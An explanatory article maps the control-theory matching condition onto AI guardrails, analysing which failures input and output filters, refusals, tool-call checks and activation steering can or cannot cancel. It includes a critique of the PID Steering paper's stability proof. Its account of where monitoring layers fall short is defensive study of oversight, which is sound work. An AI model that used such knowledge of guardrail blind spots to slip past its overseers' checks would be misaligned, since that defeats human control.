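# Which AI failure modes an intervention layer can cancel and which it cannot reach

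## The matching condition and what an intervention layer is

The matching condition is a result in control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on course. A controller can completely cancel only the disturbances that enter the system through the same channel as its own action. Builders of AI systems face a similar situation. They surround their models with mechanisms that monitor the model and intervene when something goes wrong, such as filters on input and output text, refusals, checks on the commands an AI agent sends to other software, and corrections to the numbers inside the network. Such a mechanism can act on failures that pass through the point where it intervenes, but making it stricter won't help with failures that start somewhere it can't affect.

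### State, input, disturbance and feedback

Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, describe a controller that measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold it constant while the slope of the road changes. The speed is the state, the number (in larger systems, the list of numbers) that describes the machine's present condition well enough to predict what it will do next. Engine force is the control input, the quantity the controller sets. The hill is a disturbance, an influence that pushes the state away from the desired value. Feedback means choosing the input from measurements of the state. In Caltech's *Cruise control*, a simulation model of the same kind of car, the disturbance consists of gravity on the slope, rolling friction and air drag.

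Let m be the car's mass, v its speed, u the engine force, δ a drag coefficient, g the acceleration of gravity and θ the angle of the slope. Leaving out rolling friction, Newton's law then gives roughly

m v' = u − δv − mg sin θ

where v' is the rate at which the speed changes. Engine force and the pull of the hill sit in the same equation and simply add. If the slope pulls the car back with 400 newtons, 400 extra newtons from the engine restore the balance exactly. A crosswind is another matter. It pushes the car towards the next lane, and no throttle setting pushes it back.

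The general linear model covers both cases:

x' = Ax + Bu + Ed

The state x is a column of n numbers, and x' is its rate of change. The matrix A describes how the system moves when nothing acts on it. The control input u is a column of m numbers, and the matrix B, with n rows and m columns, gives the effect of each control on each part of the state. The disturbance d is also a column of numbers, and the matrix E gives its effect on each part of the state. For systems that move in steps, as computers do, *An Approach to Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Uncontrollable Systems* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces x' with the next state x(k+1) and keeps the rest.

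The matching condition is the requirement that E = BΓ for some matrix Γ. If such a Γ exists, the controller can set u = −Γd, and then

Bu + Ed = −BΓd + BΓd = 0

so the disturbance drops out of the equation. (A working controller adds −Γd to whatever input its ordinary job calls for.) In words: every push the disturbance gives is a push the control can also give. When no such Γ exists, at least one disturbance gives a push that no choice of u offsets. Lv and colleagues point out that it may then be impossible to rid the whole system of the disturbance under any control scheme, and that the practical course is to protect certain variables of interest. At the other extreme, a machine with as many independent controls as it has state variables meets the condition whatever the disturbance.

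### Where the condition comes from

Branislava Draženović, an engineer from Sarajevo, published the matching condition in 1969. *SUPS*, a history of the field that she co-wrote (Milosavljević, Peruničić-Draženović and Veselić, 2010), credits her paper with the first formulation of the condition and counts it as the first paper in English on sliding mode control. She had studied the subject in Moscow, in S. V. Emelyanov's group at the Institute of Control Problems. Sliding mode controllers seemed immune to outside disturbances, at least in models written in the special form engineers then preferred, but nobody had settled whether the immunity held for every system. It doesn't, because it depends on the matching condition, which models in the special form always meet but other models may not.

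A cart that should come to rest at a certain spot illustrates a sliding mode. Its state is the pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is its position relative to the spot and x₂ is its speed. The designer picks a positive number c, which defines the line x₂ = −c x₁. On that line, the cart moves towards the spot at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so the distance shrinks steadily to zero. The controller checks which side of the line the state is on, pushes hard towards the line, and reverses the push at each crossing. If it switches fast enough, the state slides along the line. From then on, the cart's motion depends only on c, not on its weight or a headwind.

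The algebra shows exactly which disturbances vanish this way. Write the line as Cx = 0, with C chosen so that CB has an inverse. Staying on the line means that Cx does not change, so C(Ax + Bu + Ed) = 0, which fixes the average control:

u = −(CB)⁻¹C(Ax + Ed)

Substituting this into the model gives

x' = [I − B(CB)⁻¹C](Ax + Ed)

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in square brackets turns B into zero. If E = BΓ, it turns E into zero as well, and the disturbance is gone. The reverse also holds: if the bracket turns E into zero, then E = B(CB)⁻¹CE, which has the form BΓ. Milosavljević and colleagues express the condition through ranks: adding the disturbance's columns to those of B must not raise the rank of B, that is, must not open up any new direction. Imahe (2017), in *Classic Sliding Mode Control From First Principles*, reaches the same boundary for systems with one input, and concludes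 that the method has no power over unmatched disturbances unless the designer modifies it.

### Splitting a disturbance in two

Many disturbances are partly matched. A quadrotor drone has fewer controls than ways of moving, so a gust of wind will usually push it partly in directions its rotors cannot immediately counter. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (Sinha, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) separates the matched part from the rest by projection. The range of B is the set of all pushes Bu that the control can produce. For any disturbance vector f (the combined push, Ed in the model above), the closest point in that range is BB†f, which is the matched part and can be cancelled by the control. Here B† = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ is the pseudoinverse of B, a stand-in for the inverse that a non-square matrix lacks. The remainder, (I − BB†)f, is at right angles to every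 push the control can produce.

In a system with two state variables and one control that acts only on the second, B = (0, 1). If the disturbance is (0.3, 0.5), its matched part is (0, 0.5) and its unmatched part is (0.3, 0). Setting u = −0.5 cancels the matched part and leaves (0.3, 0). If the controller works from a faulty estimate and sets u = −0.4 instead, (0.3, 0.1) remains. Better measurement would remove the 0.1 but not the 0.3, because the control doesn't act on the first variable. Sinha and colleagues similarly divide what is left after cancellation into estimation error inside the range of B and imperfect matching outside it, with random noise as a third term.

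Changing the units changes the size of the remainder but not whether there is one. For example, if the first variable is a length, 0.3 metres becomes 30 centimetres. For sorting failures, it is more useful to know whether there is a remainder than how large it is.

The control can sometimes counter an unmatched disturbance indirectly, depending on A. Suppose the two variables are again the cart's position and speed, the motor acts on speed, and the 0.3 comes from a moving floor that carries the cart along. Because speed affects position, the motor can hold the cart in place by driving against the floor. The disturbance remains, however, so the cart's speed relative to the floor never returns to zero. If A contained no link from the second variable to the first, the control could not affect the first at all.

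### Knowledge, force and time

Matching guarantees that a cancelling action exists. A controller needs three further things before it can take that action.

Cancelling a disturbance requires some knowledge of it, because the formula u = −Γd contains d. Lv and colleagues assume that the engineer can measure d or has a model of it. Sliding mode control requires less knowledge of d. Imahe replaces the unknown d with an estimate of its maximum size and chooses the direction of the push based on which side of the sliding line the state is on, so the controller must still measure the state.

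It also needs enough force. In the model of Zhang and Freidovich (2026), in *Input-to-State Stability of Reset-Integral Sliding Mode Control for Linear Systems*, a matched disturbance d and an unmatched one w act together:

x' = Ax + B(u + d) + w

Their switching gain, the strength of the corrective push, has to exceed a weighted sum of the largest d and the largest w. A hill too steep for the engine is a matched disturbance, but the engine still can't cancel it. The push also has to be available in the right direction. The algebra lets u take either sign, but a throttle only pushes forwards, so a cruise control without brakes can compensate for a climb but not a steep descent. Several of the layers around AI models are similarly one-sided because they can remove text but not add it.

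Cancellation also depends on how fast the controller can respond. In Zhang and Freidovich's model, the control equals −d exactly if switching is ideal and infinitely fast. Real hardware that switches very fast tends to chatter, a rapid shaking that wears out machinery, so they soften the switching in a thin zone around the sliding surface and accept an error. When w is zero, the long-run error is at most the thickness of the zone times the disturbance's fastest rate of change, divided by the gain. An unmatched disturbance adds a term to the bound that a higher gain does not reduce. Milosavljević and colleagues explain that a digital controller holds its output constant between samples, so it cannot respond to anything that arises in between and cannot be fully immune to disturbances, even in theory. It can calculate the previous step's disturbance from how the state moved and subtract it,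 which works well if the disturbance changes slowly.

A layer around an AI model can fall short on any of these counts, for instance because its monitor misses the error or raises the alarm too late. In such cases the channel exists but fails, and fixing it requires different work from adding a missing channel.

### The layers around an AI model

An intervention layer, usually called a guardrail in industry, is any mechanism outside a model's trained weights (the numbers that training fixes) that monitors the running model and can block, change or replace what it does. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) describe such a layer in three parts, borrowed from control engineering. A monitor scores the action the model proposes, a fallback policy supplies a safer action, and an intervention scheme uses the score to decide whether to allow the proposed action or replace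 it with the safer one. They observe that existing guardrails for language models typically consist of the monitor and a block. The monitor changes nothing by itself, so the control channel (the set of changes the layer can make) depends entirely on the other two parts. A layer with an excellent monitor is still a weak controller if the changes it can make are poor.

| Layer | Where it acts | What it can change |
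|---|---|---|
| Input filter | On a prompt or document before the model reads it | Reject the text or strip part of it |
| Output filter | On the model's text before the user sees it | Withhold it, cut it or put a stock reply in its place |
| Refusal | On the reply | Decline in place of answering |
| Tool-call check | On a command an agent is about to send to other software | Stop the command, alter it or hold it for a person's approval |
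| Activation correction | On the numbers inside the network as it computes | Add or remove a component along a chosen direction |

Refusal belongs in this list with a reservation. An external filter can impose a refusal, but most often the model declines because it was trained to, in which case the behaviour is in the weights and is not strictly a layer. A learned refusal still works like a control action on the reply, because it replaces one text with another and leaves the user's intentions and the rest of what the model has learned unchanged. The matching test depends on where an action takes effect, which is the same for learned and imposed refusals.

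Activation correction changes a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text and revises at every stage of the network. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to compute a steering vector, which is to take the difference between the average activations over a set of harmful prompts and the average over a set of harmless ones. An engineer can add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs, or remove their component along it. If the vector is fixed and the engineer chooses only its strength, B has a single column, and the control channel at that stage is one line in a space of thousands of dimensions.

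### From machines to models

In an AI system, the state includes the conversation so far, the activations and whatever part of the world the model can affect. The disturbance is the source of the failure, such as a malicious prompt, a tampered document or a falsehood learned in training. A failure is matched if its whole effect passes through something the layer can change. For example, if a model is about to reveal a password in its reply, withholding the reply cancels the leak. A failure is unmatched if it enters elsewhere, in which case the layer can at best protect one chosen outcome. An output filter can block a false sentence, but the model remains just as likely to produce it again. An unmatched failure is unreachable if the layer has no path to the harm, as when a thief runs a stolen copy of the model on another computer. Whether a failure is matched, unmatched or unreachable depends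 on which layer is being considered.

The matching condition supports the answer more firmly for some layers than for others. For activation correction, this support is partly a theorem. Nguyen and colleagues model the average gap between actual and wanted activations as a linear system with a disturbance, and prove that their controller, when stable, cancels the matched component and cannot compensate for the unmatched one. For agents that act over many steps, there is a close formal counterpart. Pandya and colleagues define the set of situations from which some sequence of actions keeps the world out of a specified kind of failure. Outside that set, no guardrail of their type can guarantee safety, however good its monitor. Like the matching condition, their definition depends on whether a saving action exists, but it involves no matrix B or projection, and it concerns avoiding harm rather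 than undoing a disturbance. The connection to the mathematics is weakest for text filters. There is no agreed B for deleting a paragraph, so deciding what counts as "the same channel" means judging which paths lead from a cause to a harm. An engineer can use the analogy to decide what to check about a filter, but not to prove that the filter will work.

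## What a controller can do about a disturbance it cannot cancel

The cart on the moving floor can hold its position even though the floor's motion is unmatched. Two equations show how accurately it can do so and what that costs:

x₁' = x₂ + d₁

x₂' = u + d₂

As before, x₁ is the cart's position relative to its spot, x₂ is the cart's speed relative to the floor, and u is the motor's push per kilogram. The matched disturbance d₂ is a headwind. The unmatched disturbance d₁ is the speed, in metres per second, of the conveyor belt that serves as the floor.

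### Holding the cart on a line

A sliding mode controller holds the quantity s = x₂ + cx₁ at zero. Its control law is u = −cx₂ − k sgn(s), where k is the switching gain and sgn(s) is +1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative. This gives

s' = −k sgn(s) + d₂ + cd₁

If k is larger than the greatest size d₂ + cd₁ can reach, s goes to zero and stays there. From then on x₂ = −cx₁, and the first equation becomes

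x₁' = −cx₁ + d₁

The wind no longer appears in the equation, but the belt's speed d₁ does, so the cart settles at x₁ = d₁/c. On a belt moving at 0.4 metres per second, it stops 0.2 metres from the spot if c = 2 and 0.1 metres away if c = 4. No finite c brings the error to zero. Kayacan (2019), in *Sliding Mode Control for Systems with Mismatched Time-Varying Uncertainties*, derives the same equation for a wider class of nonlinear systems, which may include electric motors and robot arms with elastic joints. A larger c also needs a stronger controller. Even with no wind, k must exceed 0.8 when c = 2, and 16 to reduce the error to one centimetre.

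A common remedy for a steady error is integral action, which adds a multiple of the accumulated past error to the held quantity. Kayacan shows that integral action removes the steady error if d₁ is constant. But it can make the system overshoot, and it can perform worse than the plain controller when there is no disturbance.

The alternative is to estimate the belt's speed and put the estimate, written d̂₁, into the held quantity, so that s = x₂ + cx₁ + d̂₁. On the new line,

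x₁' = −cx₁ + (d₁ − d̂₁)

and a correct estimate takes x₁ to zero. The cart now rests exactly on its spot, but x₂ stays at −0.4 for as long as the belt runs. The first equation allows nothing else, since x₁ can stand still only if x₂ = −d₁. The cart that stopped 0.2 metres short was driving at the same speed. A better controller corrected the position and made no difference to the final speed.

The same limit applies to many systems besides carts. *Nonlinear disturbance observer based control for multi-input multi-output nonlinear systems* (Yang, Li and Chen, 2012) covers disturbances that reach an output in fewer steps than the control does. The belt is one, because it changes the cart's position directly, while the motor changes position only by changing speed. Such a disturbance always affects the state, so the paper's method aims only to remove its effect on the chosen outputs, at least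 once the system has settled.

### Where the estimate comes from

A disturbance observer is a small calculation that runs alongside the controller and infers the disturbance from the gap between how the system should move and how it does move. For the belt, it can be as short as this:

d̂₁ = p + lx₁, with p' = −l(x₂ + d̂₁)

Here p is a number the observer stores and updates, and l sets the observer's speed. Differentiating the first expression gives d̂₁' = l(d₁ − d̂₁), so the estimate moves towards the true value although the observer measures only x₁ and x₂. With l = 5 per second, the gap shrinks to under one per cent of its starting size within a second. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Disturbance observer-based control and related methods* that these methods generally lump outside disturbances together with errors in the model, so the estimate does not separate the two.

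How the controller uses the estimate depends on the channel. If the disturbance is matched, the controller subtracts the estimate from its own input, and only the estimation error remains. Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) do this for slowly changing disturbances in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, with aircraft control among their examples. The belt's disturbance is mismatched, so subtracting d̂₁ from the motor's push would not stop the belt from carrying the cart. The controller has to use the estimate to change the target for x₂ instead, a design Yang, Li and Yu (2013) introduced in *Sliding-Mode Control for Systems With Mismatched Uncertainties via a Disturbance Observer*. For the belt's disturbance, the switching gain then has to outweigh only the estimation error, so the controller can switch more gently and chatters less.

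The estimate from the observer above lags behind a changing disturbance. If the belt speeds up by 0.1 metres per second every second, the estimate stays 0.02 metres per second behind, and with c = 2 the cart sits a centimetre off its spot. Kayacan adds a learning component that trains on the conventional observer's error, which handles changing disturbances better in simulation. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (He and Huang, 2026) uses the form of the disturbance. If the disturbance is a constant plus a finite number of sine waves, the estimate converges to the true value even when the frequencies are unknown.

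A perfect estimate of the present disturbance would still come too late to protect the position at every moment. This is easiest to see in a system that moves in steps:

x₁(k+1) = x₂(k) + d(k)

x₂(k+1) = u(k)

Keeping x₁ at zero requires x₂(k) = −d(k), and the controller has to set x₂(k) one step earlier, before d(k) occurs. Lv, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Second-Order Discrete-Time Systems*, therefore include both the current disturbance and the next one in their control law. The disturbance never affects the chosen output if both values are known. When only an estimate is available, their controller treats the next value as equal to the current one, and the output is free of the disturbance only after the disturbance has settled.

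### A variable with no link to the control

Suppose the cart carries a parcel, and x₃ is the difference between the parcel's temperature and the temperature it should have:

x₃' = −x₃ + d₃

Neither u nor anything that u affects appears in this equation. Its solution is

x₃(t) = e⁻ᵗx₃(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e⁻⁽ᵗ⁻ˢ⁾d₃(s) ds

where s now stands for time. The motor is absent from the solution as well. If d₃ stays at 0.4, x₃ tends to 0.4 under every possible controller, including none.

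In a larger linear system, an engineer can check for variables the control cannot affect by listing the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. B contains the control's direct effects, AB its effects through one intermediate step, and A²B its effects through two. For the cart with its parcel, these columns are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The motor influences speed directly and position through speed, but it never influences temperature, because the third entry is always zero.

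The three disturbances belong to three classes:

| Class | Example | Best possible result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Headwind d₂ | The control cancels it | Nothing, given enough knowledge, force and speed |
| Unmatched, with a path to the outcome | Belt d₁, where the outcome is position | The control protects the outcome | A lasting error elsewhere, here in speed |
| Unreachable | Heat d₃, where the outcome is temperature | No control has any effect | The whole error |

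The last two classes depend on which outcome matters. If the parcel's temperature affected the cart's motion, so that x₁' = x₂ + x₃ + d₁, the motor could make up for its effect on position just as it does for the belt, but it still could not control the temperature itself.

An error that the controller cannot reach can still stay bounded. The parcel's error levels off at 0.4 because the term −x₃ pulls the temperature back. If the sign were positive, the error would grow without limit and the controller could not stop it. Lv and colleagues, whose method extends to some systems with uncontrollable parts, therefore require that any motion invisible in the regulated variables die out by itself. Their controller minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the square of the uncancelled push Bu + Ed, rather than protecting one output exactly.

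A control input can also affect the outcome but have too limited an effect to cancel the disturbance. Yang and colleagues illustrate an unmatched disturbance w with the system x₁' = arctan x₂ + w and x₂' = u. Holding x₁ still requires arctan x₂ = −w, so x₂ must be about −0.42 when w = 0.4 and about −14 when w = 1.5. The arctangent never reaches π/2, about 1.57, so if w stays at 1.6, x₁ drifts away however strong the control is.

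### Working backwards along a chain

Backstepping is a general method for using such indirect paths. Ren (2023), in *A Survey of Modularized Backstepping Control Design Approaches to Nonlinear ODE Systems*, dates it to 1991. It applies to systems built as a chain, in which each variable drives the one before it and the control drives the last. The designer starts with x₁, the variable farthest from the control, and treats x₂ as its control. The value of x₂ that would bring x₁ to its target is called a "virtual control", which for the cart is −cx₁ − d̂₁. The designer then chooses u to bring x₂ to that value. The gap between x₂ and its virtual control is x₂ + cx₁ + d̂₁, the quantity that the sliding mode controller held at zero. In a longer chain, the designer repeats the step for each variable until reaching the real control.

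To prove that such a design works, engineers track an energy-like quantity V that is zero only when every error is zero. If they can cancel every unknown term, V shrinks to zero. Usually they can't, and Ren explains that most proofs in the field then settle for an inequality of the form V' ≤ −γV + δ. It forces V down to δ/γ or below, so the errors end up near zero without reaching it. The cart without an estimate of the belt shows where δ comes from. Take V = x₁²/2 and suppose x₂ is already at −cx₁. Then

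V' = −cx₁² + x₁d₁ ≤ −cV + d₁²/(2c)

In the long run, V is at most d₁²/(2c²), so |x₁| is at most d₁/c, the same error as before.

Each step of backstepping needs the rate of change of the previous virtual control, so the formulas grow quickly. Ren describes them as tedious to derive for systems with more than three variables. Later versions avoid the differentiation by passing each virtual control through a low-pass filter and using the filter's output. The method also assumes that no link in the chain is ever zero. The parcel's temperature violates that assumption because no variable that the motor influences drives it.

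### Keeping a disturbance out of one output

Disturbance decoupling sets a higher standard by requiring a feedback law u = Fx that stops a disturbance from affecting a chosen output y = Cx at any time, without measuring the disturbance. Two groups of mathematicians solved this problem independently around 1970, using controlled invariant subspaces. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. It is controlled invariant if, from every point in it, some control keeps the state inside it. Among the controlled invariant subspaces on which y is zero, one contains all the others. Decoupling is possible exactly when this largest subspace contains the range of E, which is the set of all pushes the disturbance can give. Every push then moves the state to a point where the output is still zero and the control can keep it zero. *Fixed poles of the disturbance decoupling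 problem by dynamic output feedback* (2019) restates the condition in this form.

A water tank meets the condition. Let x₁ be the error in its water level, x₂ the error in the inflow, and u the effect of a pump on the level:

x₁' = x₂ + u

x₂' = −x₂ + d

The disturbance d is unmatched because it acts on the inflow x₂ and the pump does not. But if the controller measures the inflow and sets the pump to u = −x₂ − x₁, then the level follows x₁' = −x₁ and d does not affect it, although the inflow stays as irregular as before. This works because the pump acts between the disturbance and the outcome, much as an output filter acts between a model's error and the reader.

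The cart fails the condition. Its output is zero only when x₁ = 0, but a cart that is moving leaves that spot immediately, so the largest suitable subspace is the single point where both variables are zero, and no disturbance fits inside it. Even the matched headwind fails, because a controller that measures only position and speed can't react until the wind has changed the speed. Sliding mode control avoids this problem only in its idealised form, with infinitely fast switching. If the controller can measure the disturbance, the condition is looser, and the range of E may also include pushes that the control can give. The headwind then meets the condition, with u = −d₂, but the belt still fails.

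### When the correction makes things worse

A controller can also enlarge an unmatched disturbance by pushing against it. Castaños and Fridman, in *Robust design Criteria for Integral Sliding Surfaces*, found this in integral sliding mode control, a variant that works from the first instant instead of waiting for the state to reach the sliding line. It splits the control into u₀, which would steer the undisturbed system, and a fast switching part. The controller compares the actual path with the one the model predicts without disturbances, weights the differences with a matrix G, and holds the result at zero. For a linear system, the motion becomes

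x' = Ax + Bu₀ + [I − B(GB)⁻¹G]φ

where φ is the unmatched part of the disturbance. The matched part has vanished, and the bracket multiplies what is left.

For the cart, φ = (0.4, 0). If G = (g, 1), the bracket turns it into (0.4, −0.4g). The second number is a push from the controller, which changes the speed to make up for a drift in position. With g = 10 the disturbance becomes (0.4, −4), about ten times its original size. Castaños and Fridman prove that no choice of G makes the unmatched part smaller, and that choosing the pseudoinverse of B (here g = 0) leaves it unchanged. They also simulated a system with four variables. With a deliberately poor G, the switching gain had to be 35 instead of 1.5, and the controller performed worse than a standard robust controller with no switching part. With the right G, the combination performed better than the standard controller alone. They advise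 using the switching part only against matched disturbances and leaving the rest to u₀.

However, a smaller push doesn't always mean a smaller error. In *Optimal Sliding Manifold Design for Linear Systems*, Veselić (2014) chose the weights to minimise the distance between the target and the state's final position under a constant disturbance. In one example with four variables, the choice that Castaños and Fridman recommend left the state 1.48 from its target, while Veselić's left it 0.29 away.

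The cart shows how both results can hold. If u₀ = −2x₁ − 3x₂, its final position is x₁ = 0.6 − 0.2g. With g = 0, the disturbance keeps its original size and the cart stops 0.6 metres from its spot. With g = 3, the disturbance is about three times as large, but the controller's added push keeps the cart exactly on its spot. With g = 10, the cart stops 1.4 metres away on the other side. Finding the value 3 requires a constant or slowly changing disturbance and an accurate model of how a push on one variable spreads to the others, whereas the cautious choice of g = 0 depends only on B. Without such a model, an engineer who tries to correct the unmatched part may well increase the error.

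## Correcting a model's internal activations

Activation steering, which corrects a language model's activations while it runs, is the only kind of intervention layer for which researchers have stated the matching condition as a result about language models. Nguyen and colleagues stated it for PID Steering, their method for computing corrections that make a model write less toxic text. According to their theorem, the controller cannot reach the unmatched part of the disturbance. In a real model, however, that part may be close to zero, and the practical limit seems to come from differences between prompts.

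### Layers and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the activation for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to this list of numbers:

x(k+1) = x(k) + F(x(k))

Here x(k) is the activation entering layer k, and F(x(k)) is the layer's contribution, which depends on its trained weights and on the other tokens. The x(k) term on the right, called the residual connection, carries the old list forward unchanged. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to choose the next token.

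A steering vector against toxicity is a layer's average activation over non-toxic prompts minus its average over toxic ones. Activation addition replaces the activation x with x + αr, where r is this vector and α sets the strength. Directional ablation scales r to length one and removes the component of x along it, giving x − r(rᵀx). Because a change at one layer alters what every later layer receives, some methods correct layers in order and measure each layer's averages with the earlier corrections applied.

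Nguyen and colleagues show that these methods amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. Proportional control tends to leave a lasting error when a disturbance keeps acting, just as the cart on the moving belt stopped short of its spot.

### The error from one layer to the next

Nguyen and colleagues treat the layer number as time. They take N pairs of prompts, one with the wanted property and one without, and write eᵢ(k) for the gap between the two activations of pair i at layer k. The controller adds one vector u(k), the same for every pair, to the unwanted activation just before layer k. The layer itself is nonlinear, so they replace it near the wanted activation with its Jacobian Aᵢ(k), the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. The gap then follows

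eᵢ(k+1) ≈ Aᵢ(k)[eᵢ(k) − u(k)]

Averaging over the pairs gives

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

where e and A without a subscript are the averages, and w(k) is the average over all pairs of [Aᵢ(k) − A(k)][eᵢ(k) − e(k)].

This disturbance, w, arises because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, not because of anything outside the model. It is zero if all pairs share the same gap or the same Jacobian.

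Suppose an activation is a single number and there are two pairs, with gaps of 3 and 1. The layer multiplies the first gap by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. Without steering, the gaps become 3.6 and 0.8, which average 2.2. The average gap (2) times the average multiplier (1) is 2, and w is the remaining 0.2. If the controller first adds u = 2, the full average gap, the gaps shrink to 1 and −1. The layer then turns them into 1.2 and −0.8, which average 0.2, the same as w.

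### What integral action cancels

A proportional controller cannot remove that 0.2. If the average error were zero, the controller would add nothing, and w would create the error again at the next layer. PID Steering therefore adds two terms, as industrial controllers have long done:

u(k) = Kₚe(k) + Kᵢs(k) + K_d[e(k) − e(k−1)]

Here s(k) is the sum of the average errors at all earlier layers. The integral term can stay at a useful value after the error reaches zero. In the example, an integral term of 0.2 raises u to 2.2 and brings the average gap to zero. The last term, the derivative term, responds to the change in the error and damps swings.

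The vector u is multiplied by A before it affects the next layer's error, so A has the role that B had in the general model. The controller can cancel w only if w equals A times some vector, meaning w is in the image of A. Nguyen and colleagues split w with the same projection that Sinha and colleagues use for drones, and conclude that integral action exactly cancels the part inside the image. No u can compensate for the part outside it.

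The cancellation is exact only once the controller has settled. To settle, the sum s has to reach a value that depends on A and w, but both vary from layer to layer, which introduces further error. The controller may also run out of layers before it settles. In the paper's simulations, however, the integral term brought the average error close to zero. These simulations used a randomly initialised network of 150 layers and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In both, proportional control left part of the original average error, the integral term nearly removed that part after overshooting, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

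The stability proof contains an algebra slip. It bounds the error and the stored sum with the matrix

H = [q, Mh; 1, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The number M limits how much A can stretch a vector, q does the same for A(I − Kₚ), and h is the size of the integral gain. The determinant of H is q − Mh, but the proof uses q + Mh. With the correct sign, H always has an eigenvalue above 1 when h is positive, so the bound grows from layer to layer and proves nothing.

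The stability claim needs a further condition. If A were the single number −0.5, with Kₚ = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.1, the error would grow without limit even though the paper's requirement, q + Mh < 1, would easily be met. If A is a positive constant, the requirement does guarantee stability. The positive case is probably closer to real layers, because the residual connection makes A the identity matrix plus a contribution from F. The cancellation result holds wherever the loop is stable, but the paper does not establish when that is.

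### The toxicity experiment

To test the method on text, Nguyen and colleagues gave two models 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They counted the toxic outputs twice, once with a trained classifier and once with a language model as judge. They checked for damage to the models with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

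| Measure | Gemma2-2B, original | Gemma2-2B, steered | Llama3-8B, original | Llama3-8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.51% | 5.80% | 0.72% |
| Toxic, by model judge | 13.42% | 2.90% | 15.00% | 4.36% |
| MMLU score | 53.1 | 51.3 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 15.22 | 9.06 | 9.56 |

Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold on both models, as measured by the classifier, and slightly reduced general ability. The judge labeled several times as many outputs toxic as the classifier did, both before and after steering, so the measured residual failure rate depends heavily on which evaluator is used.

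Most of the improvement did not need the new terms. The best sequential method with proportional control alone reached 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and 1.21% on Llama3-8B. The further gain on Gemma2-2B is smaller than the reported spread between runs, about 0.2 points for each method. A sweep over controller settings on the same model better supports the integral term: toxicity dropped sharply as Kᵢ rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. None of these tests separates the part of w inside the image of A from the part outside, so they show that the controller works but not that the theorem explains why.

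### Whether anything lies outside the image

For a layer with a residual connection, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. It loses rank only if a small change to the input along some direction produces an equal and opposite change in F. With real-valued weights, that would be a coincidence unless training favoured it. The same reasoning applies to the average A. If A has full rank, its image is the whole space, so w has no part outside it. This argument is based on the layer equation, and measuring A in a trained model could still prove it wrong.

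Some disturbances can be hard to cancel even when A has full rank. If A shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, a disturbance of size 1 there is still matched, but cancelling it takes a push of size 100, and the linear approximation is unlikely to hold for a push that large. Such weak directions are plausible. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) sampled Jacobians from Gemma-2-2B and found that a few strong directions dominated each one.

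Even this obstacle depends on where the engineer adds the vector. Skifstad and colleagues add it after the layer:

z(k+1) = φ(z(k)) + u(k)

Here z is the activation and φ is the whole layer, including the residual connection. In this model B is the identity matrix, so there are as many independent controls as state variables. Every disturbance is therefore matched, whatever the rank of the Jacobian, and a push of size 1 cancels a disturbance of size 1 in any direction.

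The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because adding a vector after layer k is the same operation as adding one before layer k+1. In PID Steering, any part of w outside the image of A(k) appears in the average error at the output of layer k, and the next vector can subtract it in full before layer k+1 begins. The equation describes the error between the two layers, before that vector is added, and this is the only point where it can't be cancelled. The last layer is the exception, since no correction follows it unless the engineer adds one.

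### One vector for every prompt

In the two-pair example, the controller cancelled a fully matched disturbance. Setting u = 2.2 brought the average gap to zero, but the individual gaps became 0.96 and −0.96, so neither prompt reached its target.

The matching condition describes this limit exactly if the state is one long column that stacks the activations of N prompts. A shared vector adds the same numbers to each prompt's activations, so B becomes a stack of N identity matrices, and its range contains only corrections that are identical for all prompts. Projecting the needed corrections onto that range gives their average, which is the matched part. Each prompt's deviation from the average is unmatched. A later layer can alter the deviations somewhat, because the same added vector affects different prompts differently. But once there are more prompts than layers, the vectors contain fewer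 adjustable numbers than there are errors to remove.

PID Steering computes its vectors in advance from averages, so its correction doesn't respond to the activation actually present at run time. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call it effectively open-loop.

Steering can still succeed, because it does not need to bring every activation to its target. Much of the difference between two prompts may concern their subject or phrasing, and an error there need not make the output toxic. Success depends on whether different prompts need similar corrections to the part of the activation that affects toxicity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports this account for vectors built from contrasting pairs of prompts. These vectors were unreliable for behaviours where the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in conflicting directions, or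 where the two sets of activations overlapped along the steering direction. Rewording the training prompts changed the vector's direction but not its overall performance, so better wording is unlikely to fix the problem.

The linear approximation creates a related difficulty, because a Jacobian describes a layer only near the point where it was computed. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues restore the terms they had dropped. These terms add to the disturbance w and grow roughly with the square of |u − eᵢ|, the distance between the steered activation and its target, so the disturbance depends partly on the correction itself. They argue that the terms stay bounded because the remaining distance comes mainly from each prompt's deviation from the average. If so, the linear model is least accurate for the prompts that the shared vector fits worst.

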